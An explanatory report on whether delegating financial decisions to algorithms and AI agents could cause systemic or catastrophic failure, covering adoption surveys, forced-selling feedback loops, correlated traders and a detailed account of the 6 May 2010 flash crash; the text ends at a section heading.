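# Can Automated Financial Decisions Cause a Systemic or Catastrophic Failure?

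## What is being delegated, and what would count as a systemic or catastrophic risk?

Banks, funds, insurers and brokers use algorithms to make or carry out many of their financial decisions. Some algorithms follow a rule that a person wrote in full, such as "sell if the price drops below 90", while others have learned their behaviour from data. They quote share prices, score loan applicants, value houses and sell off a fund's holdings when its losses reach a limit. More recently, firms have begun to add AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions to complete a task someone gave them.

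Could this delegation bring down the financial system, or do worse, even if every program does what its owner set it to do? Most people associate dangerous AI with autonomous goals, which are aims a system pursues that its operators did not give it and would not endorse. Making such a system obey its operators would remove that danger, but obedience would not prevent the kind of failure considered here. For example, a thousand funds might each run a program that sells when prices fall. Each program protects its owner as intended, and an engineer could inspect all thousand without finding a fault, but together their sales push prices down further.

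In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, then an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, spoke of a "new age of delegation". According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), he stressed that neither delegation nor the misalignment it brings is new, since owners have always had to worry that whoever acts for them will act differently from how they would wish. The thousand funds have a different problem, because their programs do exactly what the owners want, but what the owners want conflicts with everyone's interest in a working market. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England, covers both problems, warning that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify swings in a market under stress, especially if their objectives drift. Only the risk from similar responses is at issue here, and it exists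 even without drift.

### A scale of delegation

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, surveyed the industry in 2026 and sorted AI agents into four levels by how much a person still does. The examples below are illustrations.

- **Advice.** A program tells a loan officer that an applicant has a 4% chance of defaulting. The officer decides and signs.
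- **Action within fixed limits.** A fund manager orders the sale of 50,000 shares by the end of the day. A program cuts the order into several hundred pieces and sends them to the exchange, within a price floor and a maximum pace. Nobody approves the pieces.
- **Conditional autonomy.** An agent moves a company's cash between accounts as it judges best, but the treasurer must approve any transfer above £100,000.
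- **Broad autonomy.** An agent receives a sum of money and the instruction to earn a return at moderate risk. It picks the investments, places the trades and revises the strategy, and people look at the results afterwards.

The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, also from 2026, uses a similar spectrum. People move from being "operators", who get help with defined tasks, to "observers", who monitor systems that run continuously. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, traces the idea to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

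Both versions of the scale measure how much choice a person has given up. They don't measure speed, the amount of money at stake or the number of firms that run the same program. A program that acts within fixed limits may send thousands of orders a minute, backed by billions, while a broadly autonomous agent may manage one person's £500. A low position on the scale is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a program poses little risk.

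### What kinds of program, and how clever?

A *fixed rule* specifies an action for each circumstance, so its author can tell in advance what the rule will do, but not how the market will respond.

A *statistical model* estimates something from past cases. Given the income, debts and payment history of a million earlier borrowers, it finds the weights that best predict who defaulted and applies them to the next applicant. The model produces a probability of default, and a fixed rule usually turns that into a decision, such as refusing anyone above 8%. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes banks that use decision trees and neural networks for credit scores. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also names large asset managers and systematic trading firms, which use models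 to trade, as early users of machine learning.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns from rewards instead of being given the right answers. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that led to more reward. It looks for the policy (a mapping from situations to actions) with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. To train a program to sell those 50,000 shares, a firm might reward it with the cash from each piece and penalise it for shares still unsold at the close. Over many simulated days, the program may find a selling pattern that no one at the firm had thought of. The reward doesn't account for losses that the pattern causes other traders unless someone includes them.

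A *language-model agent* is built on a model trained on large amounts of text. It takes a task in ordinary language, plans steps, uses tools such as a search engine or an order-entry system, reads the results and continues. These agents have spread fast because firms can buy them ready-made. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), firms report wider use of generative and agentic AI than of reinforcement learning or older supervised methods, and four of their five most common uses are in the back office.

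"Semi-intelligent" has no agreed meaning across these four. The most useful definition is a program that picks suitable actions for its task in a range of circumstances but doesn't judge whether the task still makes sense. A fixed rule barely qualifies, because its author worked out the responses in advance. A statistical model generalises to new cases, and a reinforcement learner also finds strategies. A language-model agent fits this definition less neatly, because it can discuss a market crash fluently and still sell into one if selling is its task. More capable systems don't necessarily have more authority. A bank may restrict its most capable model to drafting memos while letting a ten-line rule trade all day.

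### Some market basics

Most exchanges run an *order book*, a list of the prices and quantities at which people currently offer to buy and sell. Suppose buyers want 200 shares at £99.99, 300 at £99.95 and 500 at £99.60. Someone who sells 1,000 shares at once, at whatever price is available, takes all three offers, and the last traded price drops to £99.60 without any news about the company. *Liquidity* is how much can be traded quickly without moving the price much, and it depends on the offers in the book at that moment. If the buyer at £99.60 cancels and the next-highest offer is £97, the same sale ends at £97.

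Many of those offers come from *market makers*, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and profit from the small gap between the two prices. In ordinary times they supply much of the liquidity. But they lose money when prices keep moving in one direction, and many are free to stop making offers.

A *futures contract* commits two parties to trade something, such as the value of a share index, at a set price on a later date. Both put down a deposit, called margin, that is small relative to the contract's value. An *exchange-traded fund* holds a basket of assets, and its own shares trade all day. Certain dealers may exchange blocks of fund shares for the underlying assets, or vice versa, so when the two prices diverge, they buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Similar trades link index futures to the underlying shares. These links keep prices consistent, but they also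 spread a fall in one market to the next. If the dealers stop trading, a fund's price can diverge from the value of its assets.

*Leverage* is the value of an investor's assets divided by the investor's own money. A fund that has £10 million of its own, borrows £40 million and buys £50 million of shares has leverage of 5. Suppose the lender requires the fund's own money to be at least a fifth of its holdings. If prices then fall 4%, the shares are worth £48 million and the debt is still £40 million, so the fund's own money has shrunk to £8 million, or a sixth of its holdings. The lender makes a *margin call*, and the fund must either find £1.6 million in new cash to pay down the loan or sell £8 million of shares and use the proceeds to repay debt. That sale is four times the £2 million loss. In general, a fund that sells to get back to leverage L must sell L − 1 times what it lost. This is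 *forced selling*, which a rule, a lender or a loss limit requires regardless of what the seller thinks of the price.

### Three levels of harm

After the 2008 crisis, G20 leaders asked for guidance on which institutions, markets and instruments matter to the whole financial system. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks) and the FSB responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). The guidance defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy (production, sales and jobs).

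A share index can lose a tenth of its value without a systemic event, as long as people can still make payments, borrow and buy insurance. An outage that stopped several large banks from making payments for a week could be a systemic event even if prices didn't fall.

Laws define catastrophic risk differently. In this report, it means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to civilisation, well beyond a recession. The definition sets no monetary threshold because a society may be able to recover from a financial crisis that destroys trillions. A purely monetary test would not clearly separate that kind of harm from permanent loss.

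That gives three levels:

- **One firm fails.** Its owners and perhaps its creditors lose their money, and competitors take over its customers.
- **The financial system fails.** Payments, credit or insurance break down widely enough that businesses with no part in the original trouble cut output and jobs.
- **Civilisation is harmed.** People die in very large numbers, or societies lose capacities that they don't regain.

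Some alarming events reach none of these levels. A flash crash is a very large price fall that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. Some traders lose heavily, but every firm may still open the next morning. Evidence for one level also doesn't establish the next. A broker ruined by its own software shows that firms can fail this way, but showing that the financial system could fail takes a further argument with its own evidence, and so does showing that the result could be a catastrophe for civilisation.

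### How far has delegation gone?

The best recent figures come from the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the mix of respondents and the questions changed between editions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) breaks down agent use among the 105 firms that completed the whole questionnaire. Of these, 80% have agents that support human decisions, 46% have agents that act within predefined rules, 22% have agents with conditional autonomy, and 2%, or about two firms, have agents with broad autonomy. The shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

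No more than 9% of these firms use agents for the most sensitive jobs (executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers) or expect to within a year. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. The FCA noted in October 2026 that agents can already manage payments and investments and transact with other agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Firms are holding back more from caution than from a lack of tools, and that caution could fade quickly if a few competitors did well without it.

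The regulators caution that all of these figures describe the respondents, not the sector. Firms with a lot of AI to report were probably more likely to complete the long questionnaire. A global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited in CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, put the share of firms with agentic AI at 52%, well below the British 80%, though the two samples differ in much besides country. The percentages also count every firm equally, however much AI it uses. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that ten respondents account for 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of those that firms rated highly material, so it matters a good deal which two firms have the broadly autonomous agents.

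Firms have also delegated the building and running of the systems, which the four steps leave out. Outside suppliers provide 39% of the reported AI systems and 53% of the highly material ones, up from 33% and 35% in 2024. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest cloud and computing providers hold 79% of the reported relationships, and the three largest providers of models over an API (a connection for sending requests to another company's model) hold 54%. These are shares of relationships, not of computing work or money. Firms called many of the cloud relationships both critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

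Firms also know less about the systems they buy than about those they build. 77% of firms rely on deep technical understanding for systems built in-house, compared with 24% for bought ones. The Legal 500 reports that for highly material systems from outside, 81% rely on the vendor's assurances and the contract. Many firms may each have a careful approval process and still depend on the same few models, which hardly any of them understand in depth.

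The 9% ceiling on trades and payments counts only AI agents. It excludes older trading algorithms, which belong on the second step of the scale and have long placed orders without anyone approving each one. A person sets the size, the limits and the deadline, and the program does the rest, placing orders faster than anyone could read them. A bank that forbids AI to decide a trade can still execute that trade this way. Such programs were already in use during the crash of 6 May 2010, long before there were AI agents for regulators to ask about.

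## How can algorithms that follow their instructions cause a crash together?

A market can fall much further than the news warrants if the fall itself makes programs sell. Four mechanisms can cause this: forced selling, the withdrawal of market makers, similar models that act alike, and links that spread a fall from one market to another. An error or bad news may start the fall, but these mechanisms can continue it without a bug. They are older than algorithmic trading, since people who follow strict rules can produce the same result without computers.

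### Forced selling that feeds on itself

*Liquidity and financial cycles* (Adrian and Shin, 2008) sets out the arithmetic for an institution that keeps its leverage at 10. Suppose a program does this for a fund that holds shares worth 100, financed with 10 of its own money and 90 of debt. If the share price falls 1%, the shares are worth 99 and the fund has 9 of its own money left. To return to leverage of 10, the program must sell shares worth 9, nine times the loss, and use the proceeds to repay debt.

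Adrian and Shin describe the next step in words: the sale pushes the price down, which weakens the fund again and leads to another sale. To put a number on the loop, suppose that selling 9 lowers the price by a further 0.5%. Every fall then causes another fall half its size. That fraction is the feedback ratio, g, and here it is 0.5. The falls run 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and they add up to

1% × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = 1% / (1 − g) = 2%.

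If g is 0.9, the same 1% shock ends as a 10% fall. If g is 1 or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before, and prices keep falling until something outside the loop stops the selling.

Three quantities determine g:

g = (L − 1) × (A / 100) / d

L is the leverage target, A is the total value of the holdings that follow the rule, and d is the value of sales needed to lower the price by 1% (18 in the example). The program contains only L. A depends on how many other funds run the same rule, and d depends on who is willing to buy that day.

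The formula simplifies by assuming that the fund's holding never shrinks. A fund that has just sold 9 has less to lose in the next fall. The table compares the formula with an otherwise identical calculation that tracks the shrinking holding round by round.

| Feedback ratio g | Total fall by the formula | Total fall with a shrinking holding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 4.1% |
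| 1 | no limit | 5.1% |

The formula is accurate when feedback is weak but exaggerates when it is strong. But both calculations optimistically assume that the number of willing buyers stays the same as the price falls.

In American data from 1963 to 2006, Adrian and Shin found that commercial banks' leverage often barely moved as their assets grew or shrank, as if the banks were aiming at a fixed ratio. Securities dealers and brokers raised leverage when their assets grew and cut it when their assets shrank, which makes the loop stronger. If the fund above lowered its target from 10 to 9 after the 1% fall, it would have to cut its holding to 81 and sell 18, twice as much as if it had kept its target at 10. Adrian and Shin's data are quarterly totals for whole industries, so they show this pattern in balance sheets but not how trading programs behave within a day.

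A fund can enter the same kind of loop without borrowing. In the 1980s many American funds used portfolio insurance, a method of keeping a fund above a minimum value by selling more shares the further prices fall. It imitates a put option, a contract that pays out when a price ends below an agreed level. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) calls it a "sell cheap, buy dear" strategy. It can protect a single fund in a large market, but before the crash of October 1987 formal programs of this kind covered about $100 billion, roughly 3% of the market's value. Other investors followed less formal rules with the same effect.

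### When the buyers step back

Many of the buyers in a falling market are market makers with limits of their own. These limits are often based on *value at risk*, an estimate of the loss that a position should exceed on only, say, one day in a hundred. The estimate often comes from recent price swings. If those swings double, the value at risk of an unchanged position roughly doubles too, and a market maker already at its limit has to halve the position. It can sell, or it can cancel its offers to buy. Either way, the market loses buyers just as the leveraged funds need them. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand describe this sequence in *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*: falling prices raise measured risk, and firms respond by cutting their exposure further.

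In the worked example, suppose market makers withdraw half the offers to buy to stay within their limits. The sale of 9 then lowers the price by 1% instead of 0.5%, and g rises from 0.5 to 1. The fund's program and the size of the initial shock are unchanged, but the total fall increases from about 2% to 5% or more.

British regulators have acted on this problem. Life insurers used to face a "resilience test", in which they had to show that they would stay solvent if share prices fell another 25%. An insurer close to failing the test could pass by selling shares. Danielsson and Shin recount that the authorities suspended the test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then relaxed it in the summer of 2002 to prevent forced sales. This doesn't show how much selling they prevented, but they evidently thought that a rule designed to keep each insurer safe could harm the market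 if every insurer obeyed it at once.

### How a hundred traders can count as five

Having more traders can make a market safer, but how much safer depends on how different the traders are. According to the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, the same shock may lead some people to buy and others to sell, so most of the time their reactions cancel out.

Let r be the correlation between any two traders' orders, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always move together. If n traders all have the same correlation with one another, their average order swings as widely as the average of this many independent traders:

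n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This follows from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the average swings. If each trader's orders have variance v, the average of n independent traders' orders has variance v/n. If every pair of traders has correlation r, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent traders whose average would have the same variance.

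With r = 0.2, 100 traders count as 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent traders. A thousand count as just under 5, and no number of them can count as more than 1/r, which is 5. If each trader typically buys or sells a net £1 million or so, a hundred independent traders would typically leave an imbalance of about £10 million between buying and selling, while a hundred with r = 0.2 would leave about £46 million.

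A correlation measured in calm years may also understate how similarly funds will trade in a crash. Two funds can trade quite differently for a decade and still have loss limits at the same price. Their orders will look unrelated until the market falls to that price and both start to sell.

Similar programs can also steady a price. Suppose the funds share an estimate of fair value and all buy when the price drops below it. If a 1% fall brings in enough buying to reverse half of it, g is −0.5 and the total fall is 1%/1.5, or about 0.67%. More such traders would steady the price further, up to the point where their combined buying overshot. So whether programs share a rule to sell when prices fall matters more than whether they are alike.

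The same traders can switch from one to the other. Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, bought assets that looked cheap and bet against close substitutes that looked expensive. Its success attracted imitators, whose trades narrowed the price gaps. Narrower gaps meant smaller profits, so the funds borrowed more to compensate. When the gaps widened in the summer of 1998, losses led to margin calls. Traders still agreed about which assets were cheap, but many could no longer afford to buy them. Funds had to undo their trades, which widened the gaps further.

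### How a fall spreads to other markets

Forced sales in one market spread to others through the trades that keep the prices of index futures in line with those of the underlying shares. They also spread through funds that hold several types of asset. After a loss on shares, such a fund may sell bonds because its leverage target covers the whole portfolio or because bonds are easier to sell that day.

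Suppose that in each of two markets, a 1% fall causes a further fall of 0.5% in the same market and 0.3% in the other. A 1% shock then hits the first market only. If x and y are the total falls in the two markets, in per cent, then

x = 1 + 0.5x + 0.3y and y = 0.5y + 0.3x.

The first market ends up falling 3.1%, compared with 2% without the link. The second falls 1.9%, although no news affected it. If the 0.3 were 0.5, the loop would not settle, even though each market would be stable by itself.

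Damage can also occur when a link between markets breaks. Danielsson and Shin write that on 19 and 20 October 1987, much of the share market was not functioning, so traders tried to protect themselves by selling index futures. Because few people could buy the futures and sell the shares, the futures traded at large discounts to the shares.

### Where speed comes in

The formula 1% / (1 − g) does not include time, so a loop with a g of 0.5 doubles a shock whether each round takes a day or a millisecond.

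*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes a 2011 case in which two Amazon booksellers used programs to price copies of *The Making of a Fly*. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, and the other set its own at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full cycle multiplied the price by 1.2659, and one copy was eventually listed at $23,698,655.93. Fifty such cycles would raise a $20 price to about $2.6 million, whether they took seven weeks at one cycle a day or five seconds at ten cycles a second.

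Speed matters in a market because outside buyers need time to step in. A pension fund might be willing to buy at 5% below yesterday's price, but first it has to notice the fall, check that bad news didn't cause it, and find the cash. Suppose buyers like this absorb half of each forced sale. A g of 0.9 then works like a g of 0.45, and the formula gives a total fall of 1.8% instead of 10%. If the rounds are a day apart, these buyers may arrive in time. If the rounds are a second apart, the selling may be over before they notice the fall, and their purchases only help the price recover afterwards.

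Programs that trade slowly can build up a backlog of sales. In 1987, many portfolio insurers adjusted their holdings only once a day to save on trading costs. From the Wednesday to the Friday before the crash, as the market lost about 10%, their models implied sales of around $12 billion, but the funds sold only about $4 billion. That left about $8 billion still to be sold when the market opened on Monday.

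### Risk from inside the system

Danielsson and Shin use the term *endogenous risk* for shocks that a system itself generates or amplifies. This risk appears when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings.

Danielsson and Shin's main illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, but if thousands of them walk at random, the pushes should cancel out. The chance of them all falling into step by accident is close to zero, which Danielsson and Shin presume is why the engineers ignored it. But the walkers' steps were independent only while the bridge was still. When it moved, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which pushed the bridge further and made everyone adjust again. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly until there were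 156 people on the bridge, then grew sharply when ten more were added.

Danielsson and Shin argue that standard risk models treat markets like roulette, where bets don't affect the wheel, but that a crisis is more like poker, where the outcome depends on what other players do. They accept that the roulette view does little harm when traders hold diverse positions. They also claim that risk created by traders' own actions does the greatest damage in financial markets, which is harder to establish. Their evidence is three episodes from 1987 and 1998, which show that this feedback can occur but not how often.

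The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, came to a related view by studying industrial accidents. He sorted systems by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one step follows another before anyone can pause or find a substitute. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can cover for an absent one, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and at Three Mile Island in 1979 four failures, each easy to handle alone, combined to melt over half the core. Perrow thought such systems would occasionally have accidents however hard people tried to prevent them, and he named banking and finance among the systems his theory covers. Min and Borch (2021), in *Systemic failures and organizational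 risk management in algorithmic trading*, extend the argument to automated markets using 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm.

Leverage fits the idea of tight coupling well, because a fund that gets a margin call can't wait to see whether the price recovers. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, also warned that safeguards can create new kinds of accident, and a margin call is a safeguard for the lender. But his accidents begin with parts that fail, and nothing fails in the worked example. He also resisted stretching his theory to cover the 2008 crisis. Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, blamed the crisis on financial elites who knew that they might cause harm, and held that complexity and coupling only made deception easier and the consequences wider. Similarly, somebody chose the fund's leverage of 10, even though its program may then sell without anyone deciding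 to.

### A recent model with AI traders

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, a preprint from April 2026, apply similar mathematics to AI. In their model, the spread of AI multiplies extreme losses by 1/(1 − r), where r is not a correlation but plays the part of g above:

r = φρβ / λ′

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, and ρ is the correlation between the signals their systems trade on. β measures how much a wrong price changes the asset's real value, for instance by making it harder for a company to borrow. λ′ is the effect of an order on the price. Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and put r between 0.15 and 0.35. The multiplier is then 1.18 to 1.54, so extreme losses would be 18% to 54% larger. This loop is weaker than the one in the worked example, where the multiplier is 2.

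If β is zero, the multiplier is 1 however similar the traders are, so shocks don't grow. The traders' shared errors still make prices noisier, and adding traders doesn't average those errors away. But similar traders amplify a fall only if the fall affects what they do next.

The model's assumptions are restrictive. It has only one risky asset, so nothing can spread to another market. Prices respond linearly to orders, the market maker is indifferent to risk and never withdraws, and nobody gets a margin call. The model therefore omits three of the four mechanisms and adds one that works through the asset's real value. Meng and Chen acknowledge that any model with a feedback loop gives a multiplier of this form, so the resemblance to 1 / (1 − g) doesn't confirm either calculation.

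The numbers are also weak. Meng and Chen call β their least certain estimate, because their method can't distinguish between feedback and learning by investors. Their data on holdings are quarterly, and their figures for price moves within a day come from the model itself. They also treat λ inconsistently. They define it as the inverse of market depth, so a fall in λ means a deeper market, yet when λ falls as AI spreads, they describe this as a loss of depth. In their model, this fall makes r grow faster than adoption. Unless they can resolve the contradiction, their claim that the danger accelerates deserves little weight, and the range of 1.18 to 1.54 is best read as an illustration.

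### Why testing each algorithm alone is not enough

Suppose a supervisor separately tests two funds, both identical to the one in the worked example. In each test, the fund trades alone in a simulated market where the price drops 1%, and the total fall comes to about 2%. Both funds pass. When the two unchanged programs trade in the same market, A doubles and g is 1. By the formula the loop no longer settles, and even with shrinking holdings the price falls about 5%.

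The booksellers' programs would also have passed if tested separately. If a competitor's price is fixed, either program sets its price once and stops. The programs multiply their prices every day only when they respond to each other.

Testing programs in pairs would not be enough either. If three funds each have a g of 0.4, any two are stable together because their combined g is 0.8, which is below 1, but all three have a combined g of 1.2, which is above it. There are also soon too many pairs to test. Chiodo and Müller point out that the number of pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of systems, so 20 systems make 190 pairs and 40 make 780. Many of those pairs never trade the same thing, but a firm often can't tell which ones do, because its competitors keep their programs secret.

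A test of a single program is still worth running, since it can catch a coding error or a missing limit. But it can't reveal A or d, because neither is in the program and both can change after the test. Danielsson and Shin conclude that a stress test must not hold the rest of the market fixed while it shocks one bank. To follow that advice, a supervisor would need to know what the other firms hold, how much they have borrowed, when their rules make them sell, and when market makers will stop buying.

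## What happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American index futures and shares fell by more than 5% in about five minutes, then recovered most of that loss within half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is a reconstruction of the day by staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It focuses on a selling program that followed its user's instructions when investors were already nervous.

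### From the first sale to the cancelled trades

Traders had several worries that day, including Greece's finances, the British election and an upcoming jobs report. The SEC reported that by 2:00 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down about 1.5%. Prices were swinging more than usual, and the order books held fewer offers.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time, and it sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The company had made one other sale of this size in the previous year, using manual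 orders and several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and rarely hold positions for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who spread the selling to the share market by buying the futures and selling the underlying shares or a fund that tracks the index. By 2:41 the high-frequency traders had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and they began to sell. Long-term buyers were scarce, so these firms traded largely with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The CFTC and SEC staff called this a "hot potato" effect.

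By 2:45:28, the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts in total, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. The fund company's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, paused the market for five seconds. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Flash Crash*, the safeguard took effect if a chain of automatic orders was about to push the price outside a set range of 6 index points either way. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price of the futures steadied and soon began to rise. The fund company's program kept selling during the rise, until about 2:51.

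Shares had no such pause, and the Dow reached its low at 2:47 p.m., 9.16% below the previous day's close. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data and the firm's risks. Some then traded less or withdrew. In certain shares and exchange-traded funds, almost the only bids and offers left were "stub quotes", at prices such as one cent or $100,000. Market makers posted these to meet a duty to quote and did not expect anyone to accept them. Small investors' stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell once the price drops to a set level, reached these markets when few buyers were left. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. However, over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

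The E-mini was back near its earlier level by 3:08. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 share trades as erroneous. CME Group did not cancel or reprice any of its futures trades. Regulators and exchanges introduced new trading halts for individual shares.

### Why 9% of volume was a dangerous target

On most days, a volume target is a sensible way to sell. High volume usually means many people want to buy, so the program sells more when the market can absorb more.

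Trading volume counts a contract each time it is sold. If a fund sells a contract to one fast trader, who sells it to another, who sells it to a pension fund, the exchange records three trades, even though only one contract has moved from a long-term seller to a long-term buyer. When fast traders trade contracts among themselves, volume can rise even as the number of long-term buyers falls.

The program's own sales can then push up its target. Suppose that other business in the market comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract from the program changes hands m times, counting the first sale. If the program sells s contracts a minute, total volume is 10,000 + ms. Its sales settle where

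s = 0.09 × (10,000 + ms), which gives s = 900 / (1 − 0.09m).

| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Contracts the program sells per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 989 |
| 5 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 9,000 |
| 12 | keeps growing |

Once m exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11, sales don't settle at any level. This loop has the same form as the forced-selling loop, but it works through volume, so it can speed up sales even if the price hasn't moved.

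The numbers in the table are invented, but the CFTC and SEC staff describe the same sequence. As volume rose, the program sold faster, even though longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The program had no time or price limit, and either would have broken this loop. Selling 75,000 contracts over five hours would have averaged 250 a minute, compared with 3,750 a minute over 20 minutes. A price floor would have stopped the program once the market fell below it.

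### Was the large seller to blame?

The staff report did not name the fund company, but journalists identified it as Waddell & Reed. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes the company's defence that its sales were only about 1% of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day, and that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily.

The company's 1% share of trading volume is a weak defence, because the company sold all its contracts in 20 minutes and much of that volume was resale. A better measure is the gap between what long-term sellers sold and what long-term buyers bought. Kirilenko and colleagues found that from 2:32 until the pause, accounts that ended the day as substantial net sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than substantial net buyers bought. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period. Without those sales, the two sides would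 have nearly balanced, though other traders might also have behaved differently.

How the program sold is more disputed. The market data firm Nanex argued that the program only offered contracts at set prices and waited for buyers, and never sold at whatever price was available. That would make it harder to blame the program for pushing prices down directly. But the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that about half its orders were market orders, which accept the available price.

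Trading after the pause suggests that the seller was not the whole explanation. The program sold its last 40,000 or so contracts in about six minutes, faster on average than before, yet prices rose because buyers had returned. So the program probably set off the crash, but it could do so only because so few others were willing to buy. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote similarly in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

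### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which accounts bought and sold. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they identified those that traded throughout the day but held only small positions, and classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for about 34% of trading volume in the three days before the crash and 29% on the day of the crash.

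Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders behaved differently in the crash by measuring how their holdings changed from second to second as prices moved. The relationship between holdings and prices hardly changed for these traders while prices were falling, but it did change for the slower market makers. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed a gap of 34,000, and their own selling was too small to have created it.

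High-frequency traders may still have made the fall worse. Shortly before the pause, when few offers to buy were left, they sold about 2,000 contracts bought earlier, and prices dropped considerably further. Their usual way of trading could also hurt slower traders. On the three previous days, they normally accounted for about 34% of the volume sold by traders who accepted an existing offer to buy. Their share was 55% in the last 100 contracts before the best offer fell to a lower price, and 15% in the first 100 at the new price. They often took the last of the better offers and left slower sellers with the worse ones. The pattern on 6 May was similar.

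In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the version published in 2017, they made no causal claim from the link between holdings and prices, because each affects the other.

The finding that their behaviour hardly changed does not show that they played no part in the crash. A program that buys and resells within minutes can deepen a fall when nobody else is ready to buy, even though the same trading does little harm when there are other buyers.

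The regulators' staff based their account of the futures market partly on an early version of this study, so the two are also not independent evidence.

### Fragmented markets

American shares trade on many exchanges, and index futures trade separately from the fund that tracks the same index. Arbitrage links these markets, so a heavy seller in one normally reaches buyers in all of them.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, argue that this link broke, leaving the large seller with only the buyers in its own market. They treat an unusually wide gap between prices of the same asset in different places as a sign of a break. In *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (2017), Menkveld describes such gaps appearing seconds before the crash, between the E-mini and the index fund and in the 31 hardest-hit shares of the S&P 500. For example, the price of 3M shares on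 the BATS exchange diverged from prices elsewhere just before the steep fall. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash.

That order of events supports the argument but doesn't prove it, and Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". If traders everywhere were cutting their risk, their withdrawal could have caused both the gaps and the crash.

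Their explanation also fits the regulators' account better than it first seems. Arbitrage initially spread the selling from futures to shares. When it later weakened, each market had fewer buyers to absorb its own selling.

### Navinder Sarao's deceptive orders

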